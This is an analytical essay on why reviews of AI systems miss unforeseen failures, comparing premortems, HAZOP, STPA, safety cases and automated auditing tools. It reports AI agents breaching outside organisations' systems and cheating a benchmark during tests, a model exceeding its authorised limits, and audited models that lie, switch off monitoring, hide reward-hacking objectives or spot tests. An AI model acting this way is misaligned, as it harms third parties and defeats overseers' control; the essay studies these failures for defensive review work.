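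The known errors were a poor basis for an estimate because they were only the ones somebody had happened to find. The 10% figure came from adding a margin to 2% or 7%, which looks much like anchoring. Checking the problems properly is also slow. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a colleague who vets one may well follow the author's solution instead of finding her own. She would then be likely to repeat any mistake in it.

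The mistaken estimate affected a conclusion about AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems in the first three tiers, however often they tried. It assumed that another 10% had errors and inferred that the remaining 20% or so were too hard for the models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors would account for nearly all of the 30% that the models seemed unable to solve, unless many of the faulty problems were among those the models had apparently solved.

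### Tests that reached outside systems, and a release that OpenAI stopped

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outsiders' real systems, which the testers had not expected. After OpenAI made the first disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' capabilities should not have surprised anyone, because expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already pointed to them. It treated the models' use of those capabilities to cheat on a benchmark as a separate and very important matter.

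In these cases, someone had wrongly judged that the test itself was safe to run. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured evaluations. Specialists who graded the models' answers could not have found this mistake, however good they were, because it lay in how the evaluators had set up the tests. People had imagined that a model might have the skill to breach systems, but the evaluators had not allowed for it using that skill outside the test.

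OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models and told the Associated Press that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A pause limits the damage while engineers look for the fault, but it doesn't show that they have found it.

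In a case from the same month, review worked, and OpenAI acted on a failure before release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that the company gave up its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

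OpenAI had a stronger warning this time than it had about GPT-4o, because it had a test result instead of a feeling and its agents had recently gone beyond their limits in public incidents. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can act on a warning about a failure it has recently suffered, but much weaker evidence that a review would catch a kind of failure nobody had seen before. Because the release did not take place, nobody can say how much harm it would have done.

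### Why these cases give no rate of misses

Published cases are not enough to calculate a detection rate, because they include a few of the misses and almost none of the successes. When a tester reports a fault and an engineer fixes it the next day, usually nobody writes about it. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra became news because it delayed a major product.

A count of known failures doesn't show how often reviews miss serious ones. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and one of them is known to have gone badly wrong. The other four may have had failures that nobody has traced to them, and OpenAI's reviews may have caught others that the company never mentioned.

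The misses that become public are also unrepresentative. Sycophancy affected a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A neurologist happened to read a widely advertised paper and noticed the wrong name for a brain region. A wrong kidney value in one patient's discharge summary might harm her without anyone connecting the harm to the AI system. Companies also choose which failures to describe, and they have reasons to choose those they have already fixed.

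For the same reasons, unimagined failures may be more common than the few in these cases suggest. People recognise a miss most easily when they can compare it with an existing standard, such as a rule against sycophancy or the correct name of an organ. And once a failure is public, people can usually find somebody who had mentioned it beforehand, as they did with the tsunami at Fukushima.

The benchmark audits come closer to providing a rate, because an audit covers a defined set of problems. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI published how many problems the first reviewers rejected, which allows a rough estimate of their detection rate. The reviewers discarded about 1,160 of the 1,699 problems and passed about 539. If the audit's minimum flaw rate of 16.4% applied to all 539, about 88 flawed problems got through. If every rejection was justified, the reviewers caught 1,160 of 1,248 flawed problems,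 or 93%. OpenAI thought the screening was probably overzealous. If only half of the rejections were justified, the detection rate falls to 87%, and any flaws that the audit missed would lower it further.

By either figure, the developers did much better than the teachers who caught 44% of the planted errors in the AI's video scores. But at least one in six of the problems left in their benchmark was still seriously flawed, because so many of the original problems were bad. The conditions were also favourable, since three trained people checked every item for a kind of flaw that had been described to them beforehand.

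## Structured methods that help people imagine new failures

The developers who screened SWE-bench's programming problems knew which flaws to look for. Reviewers have no description of a failure that has never happened, so they have to produce one themselves. When simply asked what could go wrong, experts tend to name what has already gone wrong. Several methods change the question, and others change who answers it or how they are rewarded for good answers.

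### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method, and Collins describes the steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs everyone on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, team members write down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

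At the hospital with the AI discharge summaries, the leader might say that a year has passed and the hospital has withdrawn the system because patients came to harm. Participants then don't have to argue that the system could fail, which would be awkward in front of colleagues who have worked on it for months. The physician who noticed the missing cardiology appointments would have an obvious reason for the failure to write down.

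In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein presents the method mainly as a way to make it safe for knowledgeable doubters to speak. On a military software project, a previously silent team member said that the algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, the premortem revealed that a research team would have too little time to prepare for a corporate review, which nobody had brought up in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. These are good results, but somebody in the room already knew about the problem in the first case, and probably in the second, so they show people voicing worries rather than imagining new failures.

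### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event as having already occurred improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes by 30%. Collins objects to this wording. By his account, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. The extra reasons could be anything from serious new dangers to rewordings of the others.

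A person who imagines that a project has failed treats the failure as certain and also looks back on it from the future. To separate these two changes, an experiment needs one group that looks ahead to a certain failure and another that looks back from a future in which the project may or may not have failed. Collins attributes the gain to certainty. If he is right, a leader could tell the team to assume the project will fail, without asking them to imagine looking back from a year later.

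A later experiment also suggests that treating failure as certain matters. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, the premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Students who listed only cons were also looking for weaknesses, so assuming that the plan had failed seems to have lowered confidence further. Veinott and colleagues credit both this certainty and the focus on reasons for failure.

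But certainty about the outcome isn't enough by itself. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to judge a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, and others that it had completely succeeded. Both groups treated the outcome as certain, but only the group that imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than a control group that did an unrelated task.

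Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. In the lockdown experiment, confidence rose most in the premortem group after the students thought of solutions. That may be reasonable if the solutions work, but a team that has solved every problem on its list may also feel safer about problems it missed.

### More reasons and better reasons

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the quality of the risks found through premortems and ordinary brainstorming, in an experiment that Collins describes. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers were randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in, and suggest changes to, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which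 method had produced it. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both.

The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and suggested better changes. They were also better at identifying risks that had surprised people in the historical case behind the scenario. This comparison is the closest any of these trials comes to testing whether a method helps people foresee an unexpected failure. Some of the engineers may have known the history, but random assignment should have spread them across both methods. The small number of teams is a bigger concern. There must have been between 17 and 25, so a few unusually good ones could have accounted for much of the difference.

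An expert who has never seen a failure may find it implausible, so the panel's scoring could also discard the kind of idea the method is supposed to produce. The comparison with history avoids this problem because it uses failures that are known to have happened.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four larger studies, in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

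These were individuals predicting their own success, not a team reviewing a medical system. Listing outside causes can be useful for such a team, since the hospital's first failure began with software from elsewhere. But the team may write down "careless doctors" or "a bad update from the vendor" and then treat these as somebody else's problem.

Tools that prompt designers with examples also help them think of more possible failures. Farsight, a tool for people building AI applications, retrieves news of related incidents and suggests possible users and harms. After using the full tool, participants in the *Farsight* (2024) user study thought of an average of 2.42 more harms on their own, and those who used a lighter version thought of 3.00 more. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change.

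Listing more harms can uncover more serious ones, even if the share that are serious stays the same. If that share is one in five, three more harms include an average of 0.6 more serious ones. Many participants also moved from general worries to particular users and situations, and some considered harms that occur when the system works as intended, such as students using it to cheat.

However, Farsight depends partly on past incidents, as does the tool in *RiskLens* (2026), which ranks historical incidents by how closely their technical features, operation and users resemble those of a planned product. Such tools are well suited to identifying failures that are new to the designer but have already happened to someone else.

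### HAZOP and its guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team derives questions from a description of the system, so it can ask about accidents that nobody remembers. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants. The team divides the plant into sections and states what each is meant to do, for example that a pump sends 100 litres of coolant a minute from a tank to a reactor. It then combines the flow of coolant with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, such as reverse flow, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent harm.

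For the AI discharge summaries, the intention might be that each summary tells the family doctor which drugs the patient should take, how much and how often, and which appointments are due.

| Guide word | Question about the summary | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if it leaves out an appointment? | Cardiology books appointments in a separate system |
| More | What if it has the patient take a drug too often? | The AI system misreads a weekly dose after a transfer |
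| Less | What if it gives too low a dose? | The AI system copies an old prescription |
| As well as | What if it adds a drug that nobody prescribed? | The notes mention a drug that a doctor rejected |
| Reverse | What if it continues a drug that a doctor stopped? | The AI system overlooks the order to stop |

Three of these rows describe failures that later harmed patients in the invented example. They are easy to pick out once the failures are known, but a team working beforehand would have had many more combinations to consider. Applying seven guide words to 12 kinds of information in a summary would give the team 84 questions. Discussing them for five minutes each would take seven hours, and most of the answers would be uninteresting.

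The guide words help the team ask how a failure could happen, but the team still has to think of a cause. Before the hospital bought its recording software, doctors typed their own notes. If the team had asked a physician at that time how an unprescribed drug could get into a summary, she might reasonably have answered that no doctor would write down a drug she had decided against. The team would then have moved on to the next row.

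The question can still be useful if the team protects against the deviation itself, because a safeguard against one cause does nothing about the others. For example, the hospital could automatically compare the drugs in each summary with the prescriptions in the patient's record. That check would catch a rejected drug whether it came from a recorded conversation, a copying error or a cause nobody has thought of.

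### STPA and unsafe control actions

HAZOP works best when each part of a system has a clear purpose. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on who or what controls each part, and how that control could go wrong. It grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

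*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four stages. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system, or hazards, could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the people, teams and programs that give commands, the processes they command, and the feedback they receive. Then they ask whether each command, or control action, could cause a hazard by not being given, by being given when it does harm, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or ending too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

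Two control actions at the hospital could produce the following entries.

| Control action | Not given | Given, with harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves a summary | The family doctor never receives it | It contains a wrong dose | She approves it before the last blood test is back | Her approval still stands after the patient's drugs change |
| The IT department connects a new source of notes | The AI system goes on reading a record that staff no longer update | The notes contain things that are not medical decisions | Nobody has yet reviewed summaries based on these notes | A trial connection stays on after the trial |

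Analysts then turn each entry into a rule. The third entry in the second row becomes the rule that no new source of notes may reach the AI system until physicians have reviewed summaries based on it. The hospital could have adopted this rule without knowing that recording software existed or how it would cause trouble, as long as it realised that somebody could change what the system reads.

The hazard analyses by the London antibiotic teams and the British cancer centre overlooked many omissions and delays, a weakness that the questions about missing and late actions address. Those teams had to think of omissions themselves, whereas HAZOP's "no" and STPA's first question prompt reviewers to consider them every time. Either method would probably have led the London teams to list omitted doses, though neither London team tried one.

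Analysts using STPA can ask only about what is in their diagram, which, like a list, may leave something out. If they omit the IT department because they think of it as a supplier, they will never ask what happens when it connects new notes.

### How STPA compares with FMEA

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes fault trees and FMEA as methods for finding broken components, and STPA as a method for finding unsafe interactions. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that people who use STPA find more problems. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared all three methods on safety-critical software.

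| Comparison | Difference in effectiveness | Difference in average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA against FMEA | STPA 12% higher | STPA 22 minutes longer |
| STPA against fault trees | STPA 21% higher | STPA 28 minutes longer |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant. Participants found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. FMEA did 30% better than fault trees on a measure of coverage and took only six minutes longer.

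STPA's extra time makes its advantage over FMEA hard to interpret. If an FMEA took an hour, people using STPA had over a third more time, and with another 22 minutes, people using FMEA might have closed the 12% gap. A hospital choosing a method should compare what staff find with each one in the same number of staff hours. Fault trees start from one given failure and work back to its causes, so it is not surprising that they do badly at finding many different failures.

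Evidence from industry is favourable but less controlled. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyse a service's reliability. Google estimated that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this was the company's own judgment, made after the incidents. The pilot suggests that a modest effort can be useful, but not that STPA found anything an FMEA of the same length would have missed.

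### STPA on frontier AI

AI companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Mylius found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied one such method, STPA, to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One unsafe control action he identified was the responsible team shutting the agent down too late after a leak of sensitive code. Testing the model alone would not reveal this failure, because it lies in the team's response.

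Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and proposes it as a check on existing tests and procedures. The demonstration covers one scenario and doesn't show what a good workshop would have produced from the same material, so it remains uncertain whether unstructured methods would have missed those causes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar setting, a coding agent that works inside an invented but typical AI company. The researchers asked how the company could lose the ability to restrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected numerical risk models because no catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no known frequency to start from. They set FMEA aside because it looks at how individual components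 fail. They thought HAZOP fits poorly with a system that may work against its operators, because it assumes parts with a clear purpose.

Besides STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a related method for finding missing controls in a plan. They built the plan from the companies' published frameworks and from regulation, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four important tasks, including pausing the agent and reporting incidents, had no named person or team responsible for them. The plan named someone who could expand the agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. They acknowledge that companies may well have such people without publishing the fact. But the gap is easy to overlook in an otherwise detailed document, and they found it by asking the same questions about every task.

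A third method was to look at how ordinary work changes over time. Small variations in routine can gradually make safeguards less accurate or less independent without causing a failure that an incident report would record. An example at the hospital would be physicians opening the patient's record a little less often each month.

Some safety engineers now use language models to carry out hazard analyses, and these tools can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool, treating the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, a report emailed while errors are unresolved, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the tool's analysis. A reviewer who read only the tool's finished hazard list could not have seen any of these.

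Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make people's judgments open to inspection rather than eliminate judgment. Even a complete set of answers therefore covers only one team's picture of the system. A stronger test would fix the list in advance and compare it with later incidents, as the German radiotherapy department did with its own list.

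### Reviewers who work separately

If analysts produce different lists, a hospital can find more possible failures by using more than one team. In London, the second team's list added 33 failures to the first team's 50. The benefit depends on the teams working separately. If they had met first, they might have settled on the same flowchart and asked the same questions.

Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of brainstorming studies, which found that groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone on the same task. In their second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with group discussion, and the loss of confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and confidence is not a measure of ideas. Klein's procedure has some of the advantages of both individual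 and group work, because people write down their reasons alone before reading them aloud.

Which people take part probably matters more than how many. Suppose that each physician has a 2% chance of thinking that a new source of notes could mislead the AI system. If five physicians work independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Now suppose that the hospital replaces one of them with the person who is installing the recording software, and that she has a 60% chance of thinking of it because she knows something that the physicians don't. The chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.4, or about 63%, even if she is no better than the physicians at imagining failures.

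Other useful reviewers might be a pharmacist, a ward clerk who deals with transfers, and a family doctor who acts on the letters. But mixing professions does not guarantee different ideas. Both London teams did this and still overlooked omitted doses.

When the reviewers meet, they can combine duplicates and correct misunderstandings. They should be careful about voting, because a failure that only one person listed is likely to lose, and that person may be the only one with the relevant knowledge. Many bad ideas also appear on only one list, so the group should ask the person how the failure would happen before deciding whether to drop it.

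### Rewards for errors and expert red teaming

An organisation might also change where testers look by paying them for each error they find, and paying more when the AI system gave the wrong answer a high confidence score. This makes sense where staff check only the outputs marked as uncertain. If the hospital's physicians read closely any summary with a confidence score below 80% and skim the rest, an error in a summary scored at 60% will probably get a second look, while one in a summary scored at 99% will go straight to the family doctor. Paying a tester €1 for the first error and €20 for the second directs her towards errors that the normal process would miss.

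The payment needs a limit. Once a tester finds that the system misreads weekly drugs after a transfer, she can collect €20 for every weekly drug in the pharmacy. The hospital would have 50 examples of one failure mode and little reason to think she had looked for others. It would do better to pay the full amount for the first example of a failure mode and much less for repeats. Someone then has to decide whether two errors are the same kind, and the tester earns more by saying they are not.

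Expert red teams face the same temptation even without payment. A tester whose attack worked on the last model will naturally try it on the new one. This is worth doing because old faults can return and a familiar attack is quick to run. But 1,000 attempts are weak evidence of broad coverage if 900 of them were variations on six known attacks. Reporting how many different failure modes the team tried to provoke, and which ones it left out, would be more informative.

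A red team's instructions also limit which failures it finds. OpenAI's safety tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update concentrated on malicious users, so more skilled attackers would probably only have found more ways for such users to do harm. A team could counter this by using guide words or unsafe control actions to choose its targets, and by reserving part of its time for cells in the table that no one has tested. Red teaming would then add evidence that a listed failure really occurs, which the table alone can't provide.

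### Safety arguments that record doubts

To use a list of possible failures in a decision, some engineers write a safety case, which Mylius describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They break the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. They can also record reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and any answers to them.

At the hospital, one claim might be that physicians catch wrong doses before a summary goes out. The evidence could be a trial with planted errors. A recorded doubt might be that errors were more common in the trial than in practice, so physicians were more alert. The hospital could answer by repeating the trial with rarer errors, or accept the doubt and require a pharmacist's check as well. The physician's remark about missing cardiology appointments would be another open doubt. The project team would have to write down why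 it was acceptable and have a named person sign that answer, instead of setting the remark aside at a meeting.

Recording doubts therefore helps most with warnings that people would otherwise ignore, and much less with failures that nobody has imagined. If a document's writers become more confident each time they answer a doubt, they are relying on eliminative inference, and Stanford's objection applies because they have ruled out only the doubts they thought of. A document with 60 doubts and 60 good answers could even be more misleading than a short one, since it looks as though someone has considered everything.

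Mylius argues that without a systematic method for finding hazards, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers every significant risk. That seems right, but a systematic method does not provide that certainty either, because another team might have drawn a different diagram. He also cites a view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, partly because it is hard to rule out that a model is deceiving its developers.

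The authors can reduce the problem by recording what their evidence depends on, as well as what they doubt. For the 500 approved summaries, they could write that doctors had typed all the notes, that the vendor had not changed the model, and that most patients had stayed on one ward. Each statement is easy to check later, and if one stops being true, the approval lapses until someone reviews new summaries. The recording software would have made the first statement false on the day it arrived, even if nobody at the hospital could yet say what harm it might do.

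Such a list can also be incomplete, because people may not notice everything they rely on. The safety case should therefore include how often comparable systems have failed in ways their reviewers had not listed. Anyone who wants to release the system then has to explain why it should do better.

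## Automated search for failures and gradual release

Guide words and hazard diagrams help people ask better questions about a system, but a team has limited time to ask them. Language models can now do part of this work by inventing situations, trying them on another model and scoring the results. To catch failures that this search misses, a company can first release the system to a few users and monitor how it behaves.

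### How one model audits another

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this kind of search. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. In one seed, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a complicated case. The files include a memo showing that the hospital monitors the system's recommendations and will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. They also include settings for switching off the monitoring, and the researcher wants to know whether the system will use them.

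One model, the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation with the model being tested, the target. The auditor plays the administrator, writes the files and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

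Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models from several developers. Some models lied to users, and some tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional organisation they worked for. Anthropic already knew about this whistleblowing from earlier tests, but researchers could use the transcripts to find possible explanations and then check them by varying the situation. In one variation, a company dumped clean water into the ocean, and its documents said that this was safe but that the company wanted to keep it quiet. Models still sometimes reported it. They seemed to react partly to how much the story resembled wrongdoing, which a reviewer who tested only real crimes would not have discovered.

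Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model without looking for a particular behaviour. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), it found a tendency in Claude 4 that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which a safety team would be unlikely to put on a checklist. When researchers planted ten behaviours in test models, the agent found seven. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produces many suspicious transcripts that a person has to read, so a failure it finds can still go unnoticed.

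### How far the seeds limit the search

Petri's auditor improvises within a situation, but a person usually has to choose the situation. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and much better at producing variations on one. Researchers added 70 seeds for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), and they say they spent most of their time brainstorming, drawing on past incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. An automated search that starts this way has many of the same gaps as a hazard workshop.

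The judge has one scale for "misaligned behavior" that covers anything that might be concerning. It can therefore flag a problem that nobody listed, but only if a seed leads to the problem and the judge detects it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much a set of seeds can steer an investigation. They trained 56 language models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. An AI investigator questioned each model and could submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read Petri transcripts based on the standard seeds, the rate fell to 30.9%.

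The transcripts helped the investigator identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. It correctly identified models that agree with users' mistakes 41 times in 64 runs, up from 17 without the transcripts. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Many of the standard seeds concern sabotage in high-stakes situations. Investigators that had read the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

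*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates the next step, testing for a behaviour that a researcher has described. The tool generates many situations that might provoke the behaviour and measures how often it appears. In a test with ten planted behaviours, Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the ordinary one for nine. The tenth was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom had measured a real tendency, but only because a researcher had already chosen to test for self-promotion.

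According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, Petri 3.0 includes Bloom and can test a model with the instructions and software it has in real use. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company can trust the results. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor normally makes up a different environment for each test, so repeated tests can still be hard to compare.

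Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The changes in Petri 2.0 led Claude models to show such recognition less often, by a median of 47.3%, but the UK AI Security Institute found that models, when prompted, could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use.

### Looking for an objective that someone hid

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a problem without knowing what it was. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever earns a high score in training, whether or not people want it. Four other teams then investigated the model with various auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found the objective.

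This is encouraging, because the teams had to come up with the right hypothesis themselves. But they knew they were in an auditing exercise, which is a strong hint to keep looking after a few conversations that showed no problems. A physician reviewing a new product has no such hint. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often a qualified team would succeed.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents repeat it many times, which made it easier to see what access an investigator needs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the keys to success were searching the model's training data by meaning and using interpretability tools, which look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water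 too often, then confirmed it.

A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. But four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling many agents helped less than it could have, either because the agents tended to miss the same thing or because the pooling process failed to identify correct answers that agents had found. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

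If this kind of audit requires access to training data and internal activity, most customers cannot do it. The hospital in Groningen could not even configure the model that wrote its summaries. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that other kinds of access were sometimes more useful than access to a model's internals. Their best tools made the model continue raw text, or write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A second model supplied varied starting points. The text-continuation tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

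One of their models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Investigators who only talked to it rarely discovered this. When the tool made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so investigators knew whom to impersonate. They identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A customer can't make a model write users' messages through a chat window, so they might still need the developer's help.

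The results depended heavily on how the researchers hid the behaviour. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with an accidental flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training may make planted behaviours easier to find than problems that develop more diffusely.

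Investigators sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries described one model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery. More transcripts only help investigators check a hypothesis against evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues observe that this is easy, while thinking of the right hypothesis is hard.

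### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

An automated search can also estimate how badly a model might behave when millions of people use it. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that an answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer once may still have a p of one in 1,000. Knowing p gives researchers more information than a simple pass, because they can see which queries came closest to failing.

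To forecast the worst queries, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggest that the scores at the top often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The riskiest of n queries should be roughly at the point that only a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

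ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) turns the score back into a probability. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to a larger n. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose a vendor tests its summary-writing system on 1,000 patient records and finds that the riskiest record in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a summary that mentions an invented drug, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast continues as follows.

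| Number of records | Chance of an invented drug for the riskiest record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The chance of at least one failure among n outputs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of failure on query i. This chance can be high even if every query is fairly safe. With 1,000 queries that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

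#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecast probability was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. That share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

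Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a system look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, based on 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20. Such forecasts are too imprecise to certify that a system is safe, but they could help a developer see that a behaviour absent from a small test will probably appear after release.

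The deployments in these experiments were also simulated and were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but lacked the resources to check.

#### What the tail of a sample leaves out

The forecast assumes that the line through the ten riskiest queries continues in the same direction. Suppose one record in 5,000 belongs to a patient whose weekly drug changed during a transfer, and the system gets the dose wrong 90% of the time for these patients. A sample of 1,000 records has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten riskiest records would come from other patients with milder problems, and a forecast based on them might put the worst dosing risk in 100,000 records at 2%, when about 20 of those records would have a 90% risk.

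The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test a changed mix, and they warn that attackers may adapt to a model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. If the sample contains only typed notes, its extreme cases give no basis for forecasting how the system will handle recorded conversations.

Even with a perfect sample, the method needs a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour. For dangerous chemicals, researchers could look for a particular sentence or keyword and often calculate its probability directly from the model. For discharge summaries, the vendor would have to run each record thousands of times to measure a risk of 0.1%. Running each of 1,000 records 3,000 times would produce three million summaries, which the vendor could only check automatically.

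A check for invented drugs counts a summary with a missing cardiology appointment as a success. Extra runs will not change that, because the calculation never records the missing appointment. A developer can add a check for missing appointments once somebody has thought of that failure. A general score for "anything wrong" covers more kinds of failure, but its forecasts leave out any that the judge does not recognise.

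### Whether AI reviewers notice what experts miss

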